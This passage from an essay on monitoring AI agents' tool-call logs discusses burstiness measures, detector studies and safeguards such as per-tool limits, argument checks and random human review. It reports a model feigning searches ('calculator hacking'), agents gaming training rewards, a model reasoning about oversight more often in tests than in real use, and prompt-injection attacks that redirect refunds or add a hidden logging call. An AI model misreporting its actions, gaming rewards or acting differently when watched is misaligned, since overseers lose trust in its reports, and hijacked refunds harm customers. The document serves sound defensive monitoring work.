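This is 0.5 for 10 calls, 0.66 for 25 and 0.82 for 101. Half of the sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data have 25 calls or fewer, so comparing their B values with those of long sessions would be unfair. Kim and Jo's corrected measure uses the ratio r = s/m:

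A = (√(n + 1) r − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2) r + √(n − 1))

It is still −1 for regular calls and 0 for random ones, but its maximum is 1 for a record of any length. For one hour of the batch job, A is 0.98, because 20 calls could hardly be more bunched. For a whole day of the same job, A is 0.67, although B is 0.62 in both cases. (These figures follow Kim and Jo in treating the record as a circle, with a gap from the last call back to the first.)

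The start and end of the record matter even more. If a log covers one run of the batch job and the analyst counts only the gaps inside it, every gap is five seconds and B is −1, the same as for the poller. B is therefore more informative for scheduled work when measured across sessions than within them.

Parallel calls distort B as well. If an agent makes five calls at the same instant every five minutes, four out of five gaps are zero and B is 0.33. Counting each group of parallel calls as one event gives a B of −1. *FineServe* handles the same problem of simultaneous requests with a model that allows many requests in one short time slot.

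### Arrival patterns in recent agent traffic

Recent studies measure posts, web requests and calls to models more often than tool calls, so they are indirect evidence about tool use. They show that the same bursty pattern can have several explanations.

Two studies of Moltbook interpret irregular timing in opposite ways. Many of its agents run on a "heartbeat", a timer that prompts them to visit the site every four hours or more. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) therefore treats regular posting (r below 0.5, or B below −0.33) as autonomous and irregular posting (r above 1, or B above 0) as prompted by a human. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 545,833 gaps from the 100 most active agents and found far more very short gaps, many under a second, than random timing would produce. It attributes them to automated batch processing.

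A high B is not enough to determine who is acting. The batch job above has an r of 4.2, so the first study's rule would class it as human-prompted even though it runs entirely on a timer. That study counted only posts, so its rule is more reasonable for an agent that posts once per visit. But *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that the four-hour heartbeat did not appear reliably in posting patterns.

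Pooling could also explain part of the result in *Form Without Function*. Suppose two agents act at random times, one averaging ten actions an hour and the other one an hour. Each has a B of 0, but their combined list of gaps has a B of about 0.38. Pooling alone is a less convincing explanation for a sharp spike of gaps under a second.

Timing also varies by product. In tests of web-browsing agents, *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that ChatGPT had the most variable gaps between requests, Claude was fast and consistent, and Gemini was slow but evenly paced. The normal value of B is therefore likely to change when an operator switches products. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) reports smoother timing for agents than for humans or bulk transfers, but its researchers designed all three kinds of traffic, so the result is weak evidence about real agents.

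The largest record comes from *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on one platform. Many models received sparse traffic with long gaps. Consecutive gaps were often correlated, which is a reason to report M as well as B. The data include chat and role-play, so they can't provide a baseline for agents.

### A wait that looks like a runaway loop

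Zuplo, which makes API management software, describes an assistant that edited project files and then checked whether the project still built correctly. Each call to the checking tool read the build's status once, and the assistant was instructed to repeat the call until the build succeeded or failed. The log therefore contained repeated calls with the same input and result, even though the assistant was following its instructions and the build was making progress.

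The repetition was harmless, but the model had to process the whole conversation again before each check. The assistant also kept a file's contents in view for only ten steps, and a cycle of saving, checking and fixing could take eight or nine, so the checks were pushing the file it was working on out of view.

Zuplo moved the wait into the tool, which now checks the build every five seconds for up to 90 seconds and returns as soon as the build finishes. This cut the cycle to about five steps. The breakdown below is invented but fits those totals.

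| Version | Save | Check build | Read log | Effective number, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model repeats the check | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Tool does the waiting | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.78 |

The effective number rises by 40%, although the assistant saves the same files and waits for the same builds. Traffic to the build service may not drop at all, because a full 90-second wait still involves about 18 status checks. The service's log would show regular polling where the application's log shows a single call.

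B doesn't distinguish a harmless wait from a runaway loop, since both can repeat at a steady pace, which gives values near −1. Some agent software treats polling as a special case. For example, OpenClaw has a loop detector, off by default, that keeps the last 30 calls and has a separate check for known polling tools. Its default thresholds are 10 for a warning and 20 for a critical alert.

Moving the wait also makes a simple repetition rule more useful. A coding model typically takes about six seconds to produce its next step, so a model that polls for itself could make five identical calls in under half a minute while a healthy build is still running. With the new tool, the fifth call would start six minutes after the first. By then, a build that normally takes a minute has probably failed without reporting it. For jobs that normally take many minutes or hours, Zuplo recommends that the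 tool return a job number at once and that a notification restart the agent when the job is done.

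## Allowing for deliberate variation and for harm that leaves the tool mix unchanged

Zuplo's assistant appeared to use a broader mix of tools once the wait moved into the tool, although its work had not changed. Any measure built on shares can change like this because it counts every call equally, including calls that achieve nothing, so anyone rewarded or judged by the measure can move it. The measure can also stay the same when something goes badly wrong, because harmful calls may use ordinary tools at ordinary rates.

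### When a measure becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A supplier might want its agent to look versatile, a team might want fewer alarms, and an attacker who controls an agent might want its record to look normal. The operator can't tell from each tool's share of calls whether a particular call served the task.

Companies have recently seen employees game a simpler measure, the number of tokens each person's AI tools process. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began ranking staff by token use. Some employees then had agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which cites the Financial Times. The rankings officially played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said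 that managers looked at them. A similar ranking at Meta covered more than 85,000 people, some of whom left agents running for hours to improve their position (The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, citing The Information). By July, the cost had led many companies to move away from rewarding heavy use, according to a software developer quoted in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

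There seem to be no similar reports about tool breadth, probably because few employers track it. But this kind of padding also affects breadth, since the pointless tasks appear in the same logs as real work. A baseline built from those weeks would reflect the ranking's effect on usage as well as the agents' own behavior.

The simplest protection is not to reward anyone for the breadth figure. If an operator uses breadth only to decide which traces to open, staff and suppliers have little reason to change it. This doesn't help against an attacker, who has a reason to look normal whatever the operator rewards.

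### Changes that nobody intends as deception

Developers change breadth whenever they split or merge tools. The similarity correction reduces the effect of a split, but it can't recover the detail lost in a merge. Operators should therefore store the list of available tools with each value, so that readers can check whether the list changed when the value did.

A tool's name can also misdescribe what the model did with it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. A log of tool names would show this as an ordinary browser call. With GPT-5.4 it happened in about 35 of every 100,000 replies.

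Training can change the mix too. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined models that can zoom in on part of an image. A small bonus for correct answers that used the zoom tool made one model call it much more often, even on problems the model could already solve without the tool. The effect was much weaker in a newer model that could already use the tool.

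Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that research questions by searching and reading. The usual training rewards correct answers and properly formatted tool calls, whether or not the agent uses what it finds. As this training went on, an agent called DeepResearcher spread its calls less evenly across its tools. A version trained with a larger set of tools eventually made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the web browser, which is an effective number of about 1.1 tools at order 2. It also scored lower than the original version on five of seven sets of questions, so the narrowing probably wasn't useful specialisation.

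Ma and colleagues then replaced the contents of some tool results with the word "content". In the example they print, DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information. Calls that return only this word count towards breadth as much as any others, although the agent gains nothing from them.

Their own training method rewards the agent for citing evidence and depending on it. The resulting agent used a more balanced mix of tools and scored higher on most of the tests. The agent had also learned from worked examples by GPT-5 before this training began, so the new rewards may not explain the whole difference.

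Neither paper tested a direct reward for varied tool use. A model trained with such a reward would presumably learn to make unnecessary calls to earn it, and its breadth would show only that the training had worked. A developer who trains on a breadth measure therefore needs a different measure to judge the result.

### A harmful call at an ordinary rate

Suppose the support agent makes 200 calls on each of two days, to the same tools at the same times. On the first day, its five refunds go to customers who returned goods. On the second, someone has tricked the agent into sending all five to the wrong person. Every measure described so far that uses only tool names and times, including divergence from the baseline and burstiness, gives the same result for both days.

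Some attacks change the tool mix. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) describes an attack in which hidden instructions make the agent call an extra logging tool that the attacker controls, and a first-use alert could detect that call. An attack that only changes the inputs to a call or the result it returns adds no calls.

Even when a bad step changes the mix, averaging over a session can hide it. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) represented each step of an agent's plan as numbers that capture its meaning, averaged these over each session, and used the averages to look for unusual sessions. The best of these methods had an F1 score of 0.69. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of bad sessions caught, and its maximum is 1.) Flagging every session would have scored about 0.63, so very little evidence of the bad steps survived the averaging. The bad sessions were good ones into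 which GPT-5 had inserted one to three invalid steps, and real failures may look different. But the same dilution affects tool shares, where one bad call among 200 has a share of 0.5%.

### What a detector gains from reading the calls

Research on harmful tool use is still scarce. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. Only four of them (4.7%) dealt with weaknesses at the point of action, such as tool misuse.

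In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) ran the most relevant test, training detectors to recognise attacked sessions in MCP traffic. The main dataset has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks and 34 tools. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker altered both the inputs to tools and their results.

One kind of detector received only the name of each tool, a numerical fingerprint of the call's arguments and the length of the response. Another kind received a numerical representation of the meaning of the arguments and responses. Zavrak scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

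| Information given to the detector | AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, argument fingerprint, response length | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Content of arguments and responses | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The two columns differ in how Zavrak divided the data. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test data. Since tasks use different tools, the detector can do well by learning to recognise tasks rather than attacks. Keeping the test tasks out of the training data removes that advantage, and the detector that does not use content loses most of its apparent ability to detect attacks. An operator who tests a breadth alarm on the tasks used to set its threshold can overestimate how well it works for the same reason.

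The 0.64 is uncertain. It is the average of three runs, each tested on about 16 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the detector may have been no better than guessing. Zavrak's tables also attribute this figure to two different types of neural network.

The 0.89 could also be too high because all the attacked sessions came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, whereas the benign sessions came from eight. A detector that reads content might partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that tool names, fingerprints and lengths couldn't identify the model, but the content might still do so. Testing only on sessions from GLM-4-Flash would remove the problem, but the dataset has too few benign sessions from that model.

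Content detection also missed attacks. In one run, it caught 87% of attacks that altered both inputs and results, but only 37% of those that altered inputs alone. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the meaning of the text, even if the new file is confidential.

The same type of detector wrongly flagged 10.7% of benign sessions. If 5 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, it would flag about 1,070 benign sessions and catch about four attacks. A simpler method based on decision trees did better, with an AUROC of 0.975, but still flagged 7.1% of benign sessions. All these detectors need the complete session, so they can't stop a call before it runs.

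Zavrak didn't test a breadth index by itself. An index contains less information than the full list of tool names, so it probably wouldn't detect these attacks any better. A detector that used the index might be less prone to memorising tasks, but this would need to be tested directly.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Limits on each tool

A daily limit on the number of refunds works the same however many other calls the agent makes, whereas refunds' share of all calls falls as the agent makes more calls of other kinds. If refunds average $50, a limit of ten also caps the day's loss at about $500.

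A daily limit sometimes blocks legitimate work. If the support agent's refunds arrive at random and average five a day, a limit of ten would interrupt its work on about five days a year, and a limit of seven would do so on about 49. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, describes the same problem with runtime rules in general, where loose rules leave agents exposed and strict ones can make harmless tools much less useful.

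#### Checks on arguments

In the support trace at the start, the refund tool rejected a payment of £84 because it exceeded the order total. Another rule could require the money to go back to the card used for the order. Rules like these can run before the call is made, and can catch a small but important change that a detector based on meaning might miss.

Someone has to write and maintain these checks for every tool that matters, and the checks cover only the problems that person thought of. They also rely on other records being correct. If an attacker has falsified the result of the order look-up, a refund can pass every check and still be wrong.

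#### Human review of randomly chosen sessions

Every session has the same chance of being selected for random review, so changing the mix of tools doesn't make a bad session less likely to be reviewed. The drawback is that reviewers must read many sessions to find rare problems. The table assumes that the reviewer recognises the problem on sight and spends five minutes on each session.

| Sessions with the problem | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time |
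|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 | 500 hours |

Random review is therefore useful for finding common problems and estimating their frequency, but it is likely to miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues say the same of their own method, where a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky cases more heavily and correcting for this afterwards.

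For example, an operator with 10,000 sessions, 500 of which include a refund, might review 250 of those and 50 of the others. Each reviewed refund session then represents two sessions, and each of the others represents 190. If three of the reviewed refund sessions were bad, the operator would estimate that six refund sessions were bad in total. But if the operator found nothing wrong in the other 50, up to about 6% of the sessions without a refund, or roughly 550, could still have a problem.

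A model may recognise a test, so reviewing real sessions has an advantage. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12% of real ChatGPT conversations, compared with 0.84% to 76% of test cases, depending on the group of tests. The real conversations exclude business accounts, API use and the coding agent Codex, so the rate for working agents could be quite different.

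#### Shares weighted by consequence

An analyst can weight each call by what is at stake instead of counting all calls equally. Suppose the support agent makes 15 refunds of $50 and 5 ticket updates, instead of its usual 5 refunds and 15 updates, and every call other than a refund costs one cent.

| Tool | Calls | Share of calls | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article search | 100 | 50% | $1.00 | 0.13% |
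| Order look-up | 50 | 25% | $0.50 | 0.07% |
| Customer look-up | 30 | 15% | $0.30 | 0.04% |
| Refund | 15 | 7.5% | $750.00 | 99.75% |
| Ticket update | 5 | 2.5% | $0.05 | 0.01% |

The effective number of tools at order 2 is 2.93 when every call counts equally. It falls to 1.005 when calls are weighted by money, because almost all the money goes through a single tool. Calls that involve little money and achieve nothing barely change the weighted figure, so it is much harder to distort than the unweighted one.

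The effective number by money is a poor alarm, however, because it is already 1.02 on the ordinary day of five refunds, and tripling the refunds hardly changes it. The rise in total money from about $252 to $752 is much easier to notice. Weighted shares are more useful for deciding which tools need limits and argument checks, and the total is better for monitoring those tools daily.

The weights are also partly a matter of opinion. A refund has a dollar value, but a customer's exposed address or a deleted record doesn't have an obvious one. If the operator valued the privacy risk of each customer look-up at $5, the weighted effective number at order 2 would rise from 1.005 to 1.39. Weighting also can't detect the theft in the earlier example, because a refund to the wrong person has the same weight as a correct one.

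### How much content to read

Most of these remedies require more than tool names. A limit on refunds needs only a count, but checking or weighting refunds requires their amounts, and a reviewer usually has to read the customer's messages. Zavrak acknowledges that where privacy rules restrict access to content, the detector with an AUROC of 0.64 may be the only option.

If we take Zavrak's figures at face value, reading content raises the chance of ranking an attacked session above a benign one from 64% to 89%. That is a large gain for an agent that can move money or delete records. Reading content is harder to justify for an agent that only searches public articles, because an attack could do less damage and the customers' questions might still be private.

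An operator can get some of the benefit without storing everything. The application can check a refund's amount and recipient before the call runs, then log only whether the refund passed. On the support agent's ordinary day, this means reading the arguments of 5 out of 200 calls. The check would miss an attack that falsifies the order record beforehand, unless the application also checks that record against a trusted source.

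Zavrak didn't test this kind of compromise, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.64 and 0.89 it would close. A reasonable starting point is to check arguments automatically for every tool that can cause serious or irreversible harm, and let people read a full session only if it is flagged or randomly selected. The operator should also tell customers that people may read their conversations, limit who has access, and delete the content after review.
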